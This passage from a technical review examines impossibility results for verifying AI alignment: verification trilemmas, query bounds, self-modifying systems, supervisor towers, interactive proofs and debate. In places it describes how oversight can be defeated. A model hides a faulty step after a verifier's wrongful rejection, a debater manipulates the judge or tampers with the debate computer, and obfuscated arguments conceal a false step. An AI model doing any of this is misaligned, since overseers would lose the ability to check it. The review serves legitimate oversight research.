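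The second row has a more serious problem. Agarwal writes that restricting the inputs to a bounded domain restores tractability, but according to the March proof itself, verification is NP-complete "even over bounded" domains. A smaller domain may make the problem easier in practice, but it does not make the worst case polynomial. Allowing the verifier to abstain does, because it can then run a fast approximate method, certify the system if the method succeeds, and otherwise return no verdict. The confusion comes from defining completeness as both certifying every aligned system and covering every input. Of these two requirements, only relaxing the first reliably makes verification faster.

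Red-teaming does not belong in that row either, because finding no failures does not produce a sound certificate. Agarwal accepts that neither red-teaming nor adversarial evaluation guarantees coverage. Red-teaming is closer to the tests in the third row, except that people choose the inputs.

Agarwal also gives a table of common safety claims and the property each one lacks. "99% aligned" lacks soundness, as does the claim that training from human feedback brings a system closer to true alignment. "Safe for all inputs" lacks tractability. The table lists "Testing certifies safety" as lacking completeness, but elsewhere Agarwal treats statistical testing as giving up soundness. The second classification is correct, because a test that certifies every system with no observed failures never rejects a good system but can pass a bad one.

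The table is useful as a warning against claiming more than a method delivers, but some of these claims can be true if people state them precisely. "At most 1% of inputs from this distribution cause a failure" is also a specification, and random tests can support it to any chosen level of confidence short of certainty. This claim is weaker than alignment on every input, and the trilemma does not apply to it.

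### The threshold example

The query theorem does not fit the paper's own definition of a verifier. The objections here and in the following parts do not come from a published critique, so this report explains the reasoning behind them in full. The objections apply to the May revision except where the text names the March version.

V receives θ by definition, so it has white-box access. The proof assumes that V must return the same verdict on two systems that answer its queries identically, but this holds only if V ignores θ. The March version tries to justify the step by arguing that a polynomial-time verifier can examine only a finite part of the evidence, such as some queries and some statistics about the weights. But the time limit p(|θ|) grows with the size of the system, so a polynomial-time verifier can read every weight and distinguish any two networks whose weights differ.

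In the revision's own example, the system f_θ outputs 1 when its input x exceeds θ and 0 otherwise, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier can read θ and certify the system exactly when θ ≤ 0.05. This verifier certifies every aligned system and no misaligned one, its verdict covers every input, and it needs only one comparison. Soundness, completeness and tractability are therefore compatible for this class of systems.

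Even a verifier that can only submit queries does well here. It can ask for the output at x = 0.05:

- If the output is 1, then 0.05 exceeds θ, so the system is aligned.
- If the output is 0, then θ is at least 0.05, so the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05.

This one query separates the two systems that Agarwal uses as witnesses and leaves only the case θ = 0.05 unsettled. No finite number of queries can distinguish that system from one whose threshold is very slightly higher, so the theorem holds in the example only at this value. If the specification required θ to be strictly less than 0.05, one query would settle every case.

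The revision also gives a lower bound of 1/(2(n+1)) for n queries. A bound of this form measures how precisely queries can locate a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Any n points divide that interval into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is at least 1/(n+1) wide. If θ lies in that gap, the best guess is the midpoint, which can be off by half the gap's width, or at least 1/(2(n+1)).

This reasoning requires the verifier to fix its queries in advance. A verifier that chooses each query after seeing the previous answer can halve the remaining interval every time. After ten queries its guess is off by at most 1/2048, while the bound for fixed queries is 1/22.

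More importantly, the verifier only needs to determine whether θ is above or below 0.05, not locate it. The bound limits verification only if one puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems inside a gap after choosing the queries. But the boundary is part of the specification, which V has from the start and can use to choose its queries. A verifier that does not know the boundary has the different problem of learning the specification from examples.

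### A version of the query theorem that holds

The threshold example fails because its systems are so simple that any violation is easy to find. A correct theorem requires a class of systems in which any input might be the only one that causes a violation.

Let each system be a function f that takes n bits and returns one bit, where returning 1 means opening the safe. The specification is that f never returns 1. Any deterministic black-box verifier that is sound and complete must then make 2ⁿ queries on some system.

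A complete verifier must certify the function that always returns 0, because that function meets the specification. If it does so without trying some input u, it will also certify f_u, the function that returns 1 on u and 0 everywhere else, because it again receives only zeros. But f_u violates the specification, so a verifier that is both complete and sound must try all 2ⁿ inputs.

With n = 100 this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ queries, which would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second. A circuit for a bad function f_u only has to compare the input with a stored string, so it needs a number of gates proportional to n. The number of queries is therefore exponential in the size of the system, and the verifier is not tractable.

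Letting the verifier make random choices helps very little. Suppose it makes q queries, certifies the all-zero function with probability at least 2/3, and certifies each bad function with probability at most 1/3. When it examines the all-zero function, the probability that it queries a given input, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs, is at most q/2ⁿ. So there is some input u that it queries with probability at most q/2ⁿ. Unless it queries u, it cannot distinguish f_u from the all-zero function, so it certifies f_u with probability at least 2/3 − q/2ⁿ. This must be at most 1/3, so q must be at least 2ⁿ/3.

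The bound is standard. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) states it for deterministic and randomised algorithms, and adds that even a quantum algorithm needs on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. These bounds hold whether or not P equals NP.

If the verifier can read the circuit that computes f, the argument no longer works. The circuit for f_u contains u and the circuit for the all-zero function does not, so the two systems look different. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. It is hard if P ≠ NP, but Impagliazzo and colleagues write that "no nontrivial complexity lower bounds are known".

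*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes the same problem in terms of how the input is written down. Checking whether a string of bits contains a 1 is trivial when an algorithm can read the whole string. A circuit with n inputs is a compressed description of a string of 2ⁿ bits, its outputs on all possible inputs, and the question becomes NP-complete when the algorithm is given only the circuit. A white-box verifier likewise has all the information it needs, but may not be able to work out the answer in time.

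Agarwal claims that the barriers are independent, so that progress on one would leave the others in place. But a white-box verifier has the circuit, so on this problem it faces only the computational barrier. If someone found a fast algorithm for circuit satisfiability, the verifier could run it on the circuit and be sound, complete and tractable. A black-box verifier would still face the query barrier, but even then the two barriers are not fully separate. On a finite domain, a verifier with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ inputs, so the query barrier also depends on the limit on time.

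Impagliazzo and colleagues study how closely the query barrier and the computational barrier are related. The Black-Box Hypothesis, which Barak and colleagues proposed, is that any property of such functions that an algorithm can decide quickly from a circuit can also be decided quickly from queries and a limit on the circuit's size. If the hypothesis is true, the 2ⁿ bound on queries implies that circuit satisfiability is hard, and hence that P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture the converse, that the hypothesis is true if circuit satisfiability is hard.

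Some evidence already suggests that reading the circuit can help. Barak and colleagues disproved a version of the hypothesis in which the algorithm only has to be right on a restricted set of functions. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model of safety testing. In that model, query-based tests must err when deployment puts users in situations that the evaluation barely sampled, but a verifier that probes the system's internals can avoid this limit.

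### Systems that behave identically but differ in alignment

The March version has another barrier, not among the revision's two theorems, which starts from the fact that different weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the hidden units in a layer and adjusting the next layer's weights to match changes the order of the internal values but leaves every output the same. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ such orderings.

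Agarwal then argues that two systems can give the same output on every input and yet differ in alignment, because alignment requires good behaviour when conditions change, and internal structure determines that behaviour. A sound verifier supposedly has to give both systems the same verdict, since they compute the same function, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

But if two systems agree on every possible input, they also agree on every input that new conditions could bring. The March version's evidence comes from systems that agree only on their training data. In one of its examples, an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level learned to go to the end, not to the coin. During training it behaved exactly like an agent that had learned to go to the coin, but the two behaved differently once the coin was moved. A level with the coin moved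 is also an input, so the two agents are not equivalent over the full input domain, and a verifier that covered the domain would find the difference.

There are two ways to rescue the idea, but both change the question. One is to define alignment in terms of the internal values themselves, for example by requiring that a system contain no plan to deceive its users, even one it never acts on. The other is to let the system continue to learn after the verifier has examined it. Reordering the units would still make no difference under ordinary gradient training, because training treats every unit in the same way, but rescaling them would. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the next training step changes the original and rescaled networks by different amounts, so their outputs can then differ.

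Suppose that alignment does depend on internal values. Agarwal's definition of soundness requires only that every certified system is aligned, so a verifier that reads the weights could satisfy it by certifying the aligned member of a pair and rejecting the other. The March version says that such a verifier would be judging the labels on the internals rather than the computation, but in this case the specification is about the internals.

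The assumptions of the March theorem also contradict each other. One is that alignment is a non-trivial semantic property, which means it depends only on the function a system computes, and another is that alignment can differ between two systems that compute the same function. No property can satisfy both, so the theorem as stated in the March version applies to nothing.

The argument also never uses tractability, although it is supposed to show that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. If it worked, no verifier could be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time, and the first pair in Agarwal's list would be impossible. Dropping this barrier was therefore an improvement. It did not weaken the trilemma, because the computational theorem alone establishes the trilemma for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP.

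### What the experiment measures

The revision reports an experiment on a small network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, which gave the right answer on 95% of the points in a grid. A sound verification method tried to certify the network on larger and larger parts of the safe region. It succeeded on parts that covered up to 49% of the region, and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. (These percentages are the squares of 0.7 and 0.8, so the parts were probably squares whose sides grew in steps of a tenth.)

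The method uses interval bounds. It starts with a range of values for each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce. If the final range meets the specification, so does the network. However, the ranges can be much too wide. If two hidden units both compute x and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0. Interval bounds do not track the relationship between the two units, so for x between 0 and 1 they give an output range from −1 to 1.

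The inconclusive results therefore do not show that the question was too hard to answer. Each hidden unit switches on along one line in the plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529 regions. Inside each region the output is a linear function of the inputs, so its largest and smallest values on a bounded region occur at corners. If the part under examination is a rectangle, the corners are

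- at most 496 points where two of the lines cross,
- at most 64 points where a line meets the edge of the rectangle, and
- the rectangle's own four corners.

A program could find these 564 points from the weights, evaluate the network at each and determine exactly whether the output stays within a given limit. This check is sound and complete for this network and would take a fraction of a second. For wider two-input networks of the same kind, the number of points grows only with the square of the number of hidden units. The exponential growth behind the trilemma appears when the number of inputs or layers increases, which the experiment did not test.

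It is also unclear whether the method failed to certify anything it should have certified. The network was wrong on 5% of the grid, and some of those errors may lie in the safe region. If so, the network violates the specification on the larger parts, and a sound verifier should withhold a certificate. An exact check would have shown whether the method lost completeness or correctly refused to certify.

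The experiment illustrates how a fast, sound method can become unable to reach a verdict as the domain grows. It does not bear on the query theorem, because interval bounds are computed from the weights, not from answers to queries.

### How much soundness can cost

Another line of work measures what a verifier loses when it is required to be sound. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check a language model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before giving an answer. The verifier is not given the specification and must learn it from an expert's corrections.

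The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with the expert. In each round it receives a problem and a chain of reasoning steps, and either names the first faulty step or accepts the whole chain. The expert then reveals the correct verdict. Accepting a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake.

If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that still agree with everything the expert has said. Each time it is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong too, and it discards them, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

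A learner that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step if any remaining candidate rejects it, because that candidate might be the right one. Each wrong rejection eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes. For some sets H, it cannot do better. Suppose exactly one chain is faulty, and each candidate rejects a different chain and accepts all the others. If an adversary presents the correct chains one at a time, the learner must reject each of them, and it eliminates only one candidate each time. With 2²⁰ candidates, the majority rule makes at most 20 mistakes, while the sound learner can make 1,048,575.

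The total number of mistakes falls very quickly if the learner may make even a few soundness mistakes. In the example with one faulty chain, a learner allowed one such mistake can accept every chain. When it accepts the faulty one, the expert's correction identifies the right verifier, so the learner makes one mistake in all. A general formula from Balcan and colleagues implies that, for any set of 2²⁰ candidates, a learner needs to make at most 1,447 mistakes in total if one may be a soundness mistake, and at most 184 if two may be. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single wrong approval could do, since the learner in the example approves the only faulty chain.

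Some specifications can be learned soundly with far fewer mistakes. Balcan and colleagues consider puzzles in which a farmer has to ferry items across a river, and the rules determine which moves are legal. If there are m possible moves, there are 2ᵐ candidate rulebooks. A sound learner can keep a list of moves it knows to be legal and reject any chain that uses a move not on the list. Each wrong rejection adds at least one move to the list, so the learner makes at most m = log₂|H| mistakes. By contrast, in the example with one faulty chain, each correct chain rules out only one possibility.

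*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper that Balcan also led, finds a similar limit when the examples come from a fixed distribution. A verifier that must reject all faulty reasoning, including kinds absent from its training data, may need a number of training examples proportional to |H|. With |H|/4 examples or fewer, the worst-case error is at least 1/3. The verifier needs far fewer examples if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner can see them.

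These limits differ from Agarwal's in two ways. They hold even if the learner has unlimited computing time, because it does not know the specification. They are also worst-case results that assume H contains the right verifier. If no candidate in H captures what the expert wants, the guarantees do not apply.

Completeness mistakes often do little harm in this setting because the model can try again. A model that gets each step right half the time has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 steps all right. If a verifier checks every step and the model retries each rejected one, the model can succeed far more often. Balcan and colleagues prove that with a fully sound verifier the combined system never outputs a faulty chain, though it sometimes outputs "I don't know".

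Rejections can still do harm if they change what the model does next. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that proposes a hidden faulty step only after the verifier has wrongly rejected a correct one. A perfect verifier makes no wrong rejections, so a verifier trained on its decisions has no examples of this situation and may accept the faulty step. Training the verifier on the consequences of its own decisions, with the expert's corrections, greatly reduces the rate of such errors.

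## The case that self-modifying systems and AI supervisors cannot be certified

So far the verifier has examined a system that stays the same, but one that retrains itself or rewrites its code may have become a different program by the time the verifier finishes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change, and that only a system that has stopped changing can stay certified. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because someone would then have to certify the second.

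### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable map Φ. It takes the number x of a program and always returns the number Φ(x) of the next version, so repeated use of Φ produces a sequence of versions. A set P contains the functions that count as safe, and a program is safe if the function it computes is in P. The theorem makes three assumptions:

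- A program that never answers any input is unsafe.
- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function as each other.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it leaves a program that never answers unsafe.

Let PRESERVE be the set of programs x for which x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that PRESERVE is undecidable. By the second assumption, whether x belongs to PRESERVE depends only on the function that x computes, so membership is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because PRESERVE contains the program that never answers but not the safe program that Φ makes unsafe. Undecidability then follows from Rice's theorem.

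This proof is correct, but it needs the second assumption. Suppose Φ replaces one safe program q with a program that loops forever and leaves every other program unchanged. PRESERVE then contains every program except q, and an algorithm can decide it by comparing a program's number with q's. This Φ violates the assumption because it does not change the other programs that compute the same function as q.

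Ordinary training violates the assumption too. Two networks that give the same output on every input can give different outputs after the next training step, as the rescaled networks in the previous section illustrate. The theorem as stated therefore covers systems whose self-modifications depend only on their behavior, but not networks updated by gradient training.

### From the theorem to the claimed dichotomy

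As a corollary, Gumbau Mezquita states that no algorithm can determine whether Φ(x) is safe, even given that x is safe, and that a system can be permanently certified only once its function has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita regards such a system as narrow, and concludes that an AI cannot be both general and permanently certifiable.

Neither part follows. The objections below apply to the current version of the paper. They do not come from a published critique, so this section gives the reasoning in full.

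PRESERVE includes programs that are unsafe both before and after the change. To decide whether a program belongs to it, an algorithm may have to determine whether the program is safe now, which is undecidable. The corollary assumes that the program's current safety is known, so it concerns an easier question than the theorem does.

The paper's own example shows the difference. A program in this example is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and Φ modifies a program so that it keeps its answer on input 0 and never answers any other input. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm given a safe x can always correctly answer that Φ(x) is unsafe. PRESERVE is then the set of programs that fail to answer some input before modification, and it is undecidable for that reason alone.

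Some systems can be certified even though they keep changing. Suppose a program is safe if it returns a nonzero number on every input. Version 0 always returns 1, and each later version runs the one before it on inputs 0 and 1. If both runs return the same number c, the new version returns c + 1 on every input. Otherwise, it returns 0 on every input. Version t therefore always returns t + 1, so no two versions compute the same function. A one-line induction still certifies all of them, because version 0 always returns a positive number and adding one to a positive number never gives 0.

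This rule satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem:

- The next version depends only on the answers that the current one gives.
- A program that never answers produces another that never answers.
- A program that returns 1 on input 0 and 2 on every other input is safe, but its next version always returns 0.

PRESERVE is therefore undecidable for this rule, although the sequence that starts from version 0 has a permanent certificate. The first part of the corollary also fails here, because a safe program always returns an answer. An algorithm can run the program on 0 and 1 and compare the results to determine whether the next version will be safe.

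A self-modifying program can do more than return a fixed number and still never return 0. Suppose version t runs whatever program its input describes and, if that run finishes, adds t + 1 to the result. Every version can carry out any computation, every version differs from the last, and none ever returns 0. A universal Turing machine is general without changing at all. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as general only while it keeps modifying itself without restriction, so the conflict between being general and staying unchanged is partly a matter of definition.

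A weaker version of the corollary is true. For some ways of producing the next version from the current one, no algorithm can predict for every safe program whether its next version is safe. Suppose "safe" has the same meaning as before, all pairs of a program e and an input w are numbered from 1 upwards, and the next version reads the current version's answer to input 0 as the number of such a pair. On input n, the next version runs e on w for n steps and returns 0 if e has halted and 1 if it has not. For every pair, the program that always returns that pair's number is safe, and its next version is safe exactly when e never halts on w. An algorithm that made the prediction for every safe program would therefore solve the halting problem.

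Some rules of self-modification therefore make the next version's safety undecidable, even when the current version is known to be safe. This rule does so because it lets the current version base its successor on any program, which makes judging the successor as hard as judging an arbitrary program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if a developer permits only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

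The paper also warns of an uncertified window, when a system runs its new version before the verifier has finished and nobody yet knows whether that version is safe. The remedy is to keep the old version running until the new one is certified. A sound verifier that may abstain can then keep the whole sequence of versions safe, since every version that runs has a certificate. Gumbau Mezquita objects that re-certification comes with "no general guarantee of correctness", but the theorems rule out only a guarantee of completeness. The verifier may reject good upgrades, and at some point it might start rejecting all of them, which would leave the system safe but unable to improve.

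### Who supervises the supervisor

Scalable oversight is the name for methods by which people, or AI systems they trust, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents it as a tower M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each system checks the one below. The argument for an endless regress has three steps:

1. To check everything that a Turing-complete system might do, a supervisor must be Turing-complete itself, and is therefore an artificial general intelligence (AGI).
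2. As an AGI that modifies itself, the supervisor falls under the persistence theorem, so no algorithm can certify that it will go on supervising correctly.
3. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level, so every finite tower has an uncertified top.

According to the paper, weaker supervisors fail for a different reason. They examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so a modification can break the rule elsewhere without being detected. The paper finds "no safe interior" between supervisors too weak to see a violation and those too strong to be certified.

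The first step confuses Turing-completeness with general intelligence. An interpreter for a simple programming language is Turing-complete but is not an AGI. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor modifies itself, which a Turing-complete system does not have to do. People could freeze the supervisor while the system below it keeps changing, and by the paper's own corollary, a system that has stopped changing can keep its certificate. Someone would still have to establish that the frozen supervisor is sound, but only once.

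The argument about weak supervisors holds for supervisors that judge only by outputs on a fixed list of inputs, since a modification can change the output for an input not on the list. Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that halts, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads the code does not have to check inputs one at a time.

A real difficulty remains at the top of the tower, where people have to rely on some verifier that nothing else has checked.

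### What trusting a verifier costs

Suppose people do rely on an AI verifier, and it deserves their trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that there are still programs it cannot settle and that the people who trust it can. Their AI system receives an instance of a task and either answers or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
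- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- The system is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system also solves that instance with some probability above zero.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. The main task is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Given a deterministic verifier A that always stops, they build a program G that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A returns "well-behaved"; otherwise, it returns 0 and stops.

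If A certified G as well-behaved, G would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never certifies G, so G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that G is well-behaved, but A can never certify it. G closely resembles the safe program that Pérez-Acle constructs from a sound rulebook. This argument adds a comparison between the verifier and the people who trust it.

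A longer construction covers verifiers that make random choices or sometimes fail to stop. Here G takes a program P and a text T, and first checks whether T is a valid record of the verifier A examining P. This check always finishes, even if A might not. If T is valid and ends with "well-behaved", G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If any possible run of A called G well-behaved, someone could run G on its own code and the record of that run. G's output would then have to equal "Not" followed by the same output, which is impossible.

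The same method works for harm. Panigrahy and Sharan call a program harmless if it never enters certain states specified in advance, such as opening the safe. The program that defeats A runs A on its own code and opens the safe if A returns "harmless". The proof requires that A always stops and that A never enters a harmful state itself, because otherwise every program that ran A would be harmful for that reason alone. The theorem extends to every non-trivial semantic property under a similar condition on A.

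Two further results make weaker assumptions about the task and the system. The first concerns whether a program halts within T steps, which is decidable. For every T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and a short proof of this whose length does not depend on T. An accurate verifier that runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a constant, must answer "don't know" for that program. If T is a trillion, the verifier needs almost a trillion steps to settle a question that people who trust it can settle with a proof of a few lines.

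The other result allows A to be wrong sometimes, as long as it is calibrated. When A outputs "halts" with probability p, the true probability that the program halts must lie within 0.25 of p, and the same applies to "does not halt". Some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet a calibrated verifier that always stops abstains on it every time.

The comparison with humans is uneven because the human proof assumes that A is accurate, while A is not given that assumption. The argument does not rule out A proving that, if A is accurate, G is well-behaved. The human proof also fails if A is inaccurate, because A may then approve G, and G will loop forever. Since Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in A to rest on testing, what they call provable may be no more certain than the tests.

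In the simple version of the construction, G takes no input and stops, so anyone can find out what it does by running it, without trusting A. This takes only slightly longer than running A. A cannot do the same within its own running time, because a run of G contains a complete run of A, but any slightly slower verifier can, whether human or machine. The same construction works against people. If a program opens a safe as soon as a certain inspector signs a statement that it never will, that inspector cannot truthfully sign, although a colleague can see that the program will not open the safe as long as the inspector is honest.

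Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the claim by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows that human mathematical insight exceeds any machine's, and they do not argue that human reasoning is superior in general. They concede that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Training A to accept G only produces a new exception, just as adding an omitted program to a rulebook does.

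An AI used as a verifier therefore loses some completeness, and in the theorem this loss occurs on programs that refer to the verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan tentatively suggest that such programs may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities. A coding agent might well write a script that calls the same model to review the script before it runs. Blocking calls to the verifier would not exclude every case, because a program can contain its own copy of the verifier. As with Pérez-Acle's omitted programs, though, a gatekeeper loses little by refusing such scripts.

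### Weak checkers and strong provers

In Gumbau Mezquita's tower, a supervisor has to work out for itself whether the system below is safe. It could instead demand evidence, such as a proof. Finding a proof may take great ability, but checking one only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. A proof checker always stops, and its running time depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find.

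A simple program can check a proof that experts cannot yet follow, as happened with the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

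Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone still has to translate the theorem into Lean's language, and if the translation is wrong, Lean may correctly verify a different theorem from the one intended. The same can happen with a specification for an AI system.

A verifier can check even more if it may ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier that runs in polynomial time and has access to random numbers exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, while even a dishonest prover has at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

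Suppose a logical formula takes 100 bits, mentions its variables at most 1,000 times in total, and has the value 1 on exactly the inputs that make a system open the safe. The prover claims that there are no such inputs, so that the sum of the formula's values over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is 0. The sum-check protocol tests this claim as follows:

1. Both sides turn the formula into a polynomial p by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. On zeros and ones, p agrees with the formula, but it also accepts other numbers. All arithmetic is modulo a prime slightly larger than 2¹⁰⁰.
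2. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X). It is supposed to be the sum of p(X, x₂, …, x₁₀₀) over all ways of setting the other 99 variables to 0 or 1. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0.
3. The verifier chooses a random number r₁, and the prover now has to show that s₁(r₁) really is the sum of p(r₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀). They treat the second variable as they treated the first, and so on.
4. After 100 rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier computes p at that one point and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

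If some input opens the safe, the true sum is not 0, so a prover can pass the first check only by sending the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 agree on at most 1,000 points, so a random r₁ will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to defend. The same happens in later rounds until the verifier catches the error at the end. The chance that a false claim survives all 100 rounds is at most 100 × 1,000 / 2¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10²⁵. A black-box verifier working alone would have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to be certain.

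Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem in PSPACE. Agarwal's trilemma does not exclude them, because it concerns a verifier that works alone. With a prover's help, the verifier can be tractable and sound apart from a negligible chance of error. Completeness then depends on the prover, which in the example has to add up 2⁹⁹ terms for each value it computes in the first round. No known method computes such sums efficiently for every formula. A prover that cannot compute them will fail to convince the verifier of some true claims, but this does not make the verifier more likely to accept false ones.

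The sum-check verifier is also a counterexample to the argument that a weak supervisor must have a blind spot. It evaluates the polynomial at a single point, but the prover cannot arrange to behave well there, because the verifier chooses the point at random and the prover has to commit to each claim before seeing the next random number. But the verifier needs white-box access, because it has to know the formula.

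In general, the safety of programs that may run forever still cannot be verified. Suppose there were a verifier that always stops, and that for every safe program, but no unsafe one, some prover with a finite description could convince it that the program is safe. Anyone could then calculate how often that prover convinces the verifier, so the prover's description would be finite evidence that the program is safe. This would make the safe programs confirmable, which they are not.

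### Debate

Few questions about an AI system's conduct are stated as formulas. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to bring the advantage of interactive proofs to questions that need human judgement. In the version the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes, a human judge chooses between two possible answers to a question. A different AI system argues for each answer, and training rewards the system that persuades the judge. The hope is that the debaters will narrow a large disagreement down to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

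In a simple case, Alice claims that a logical circuit with a billion gates outputs 1, and she writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. If Alice's claim is false, there must be such a gate, since otherwise the output would be 0. If her claim is true and she writes the correct values, there is no such gate for Bob to name. The judge reads 30 bits to identify the gate and three more for its output and two inputs, or 33 bits in all. Neither debater has to do much more than evaluate the circuit once.

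Irving, Christiano and Amodei observed that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a system never opens the safe. Bob can refute her with an input on which it does, and the judge can check that input by running the system once. But finding the input is in general as hard as circuit satisfiability, and if Bob cannot find it, Alice wins with a false claim. Soundness in debate therefore depends on an opponent who is able to find the flaw and motivated to report it, whereas the sum-check protocol is sound against every prover without an opponent.

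Later theorems replace perfect play with more realistic assumptions. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. They assume that a procedure of polynomial length, which may consult human judgement, would settle the question, and that the honest debater can carry it out. If the human judgements vary at random, small changes in their probabilities must also not affect the outcome too much.

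In 2026 Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed that, for every problem debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This result also assumes perfect play, and it measures the judge's effort, not the debaters'.

The most serious problem for the earlier protocols is the obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into many steps so that nobody can find the false step. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion is false. But the test does not produce a factor, so if the debate's rules require him to name the false assertion, he has to factor the number or guess.

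Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with a protocol in which Bob gives a probability for each step instead of having to name a false one. He might say that each range has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a factor. Alice must then choose a step where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she does not know where the factor is either, she cannot reliably do so.

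The theorem assumes that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. Alice's argument about the prime is unstable because it needs all 1,000 steps to be true, and doubts of one in 1,000 about each step can add up to certainty that at least one step is false. An argument from several independent lines of evidence is more stable. An honest debater may have no stable argument for a true answer, so the protocol loses some completeness.

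In an online comment, Irving lists the requirements as stability, compactness and "A-provability", which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. A-provability rules out the trick of turning an arbitrary problem into polynomials, as in the sum-check protocol, so that a false claim conflicts with the truth at a great many points. This would provide plenty of independent evidence, and hence stability, but Alice usually couldn't feasibly compute that evidence.

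No one knows how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Irving adds that the experiments since the original paper, on debate and other forms of scalable oversight, have lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. That no such arguments appeared in those experiments is therefore weak evidence that debate is free of them. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and datasets built to provoke the problem.

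In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) argue that under three further conditions, debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of making the training signal reward what people want. Debate would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration, so that training does not leave important strategies untried. A model that never tries to expose a certain kind of lie will not learn to do so, even if the rules would reward it.

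The theorems also cover only the best arguments within the rules of the debate. A system that plans how to win may consider other options, such as manipulating the judge or tampering with the computer that runs the debate.

Irving defended a more hopeful view of the field in August 2026, in a 90-minute public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from superintelligent AI. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed, with a higher hand meaning stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky proposed that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled high disagreement. They then discussed the plans of Resolution, the new organisation where Irving is chief scientist, before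 discussing scalable oversight in depth.

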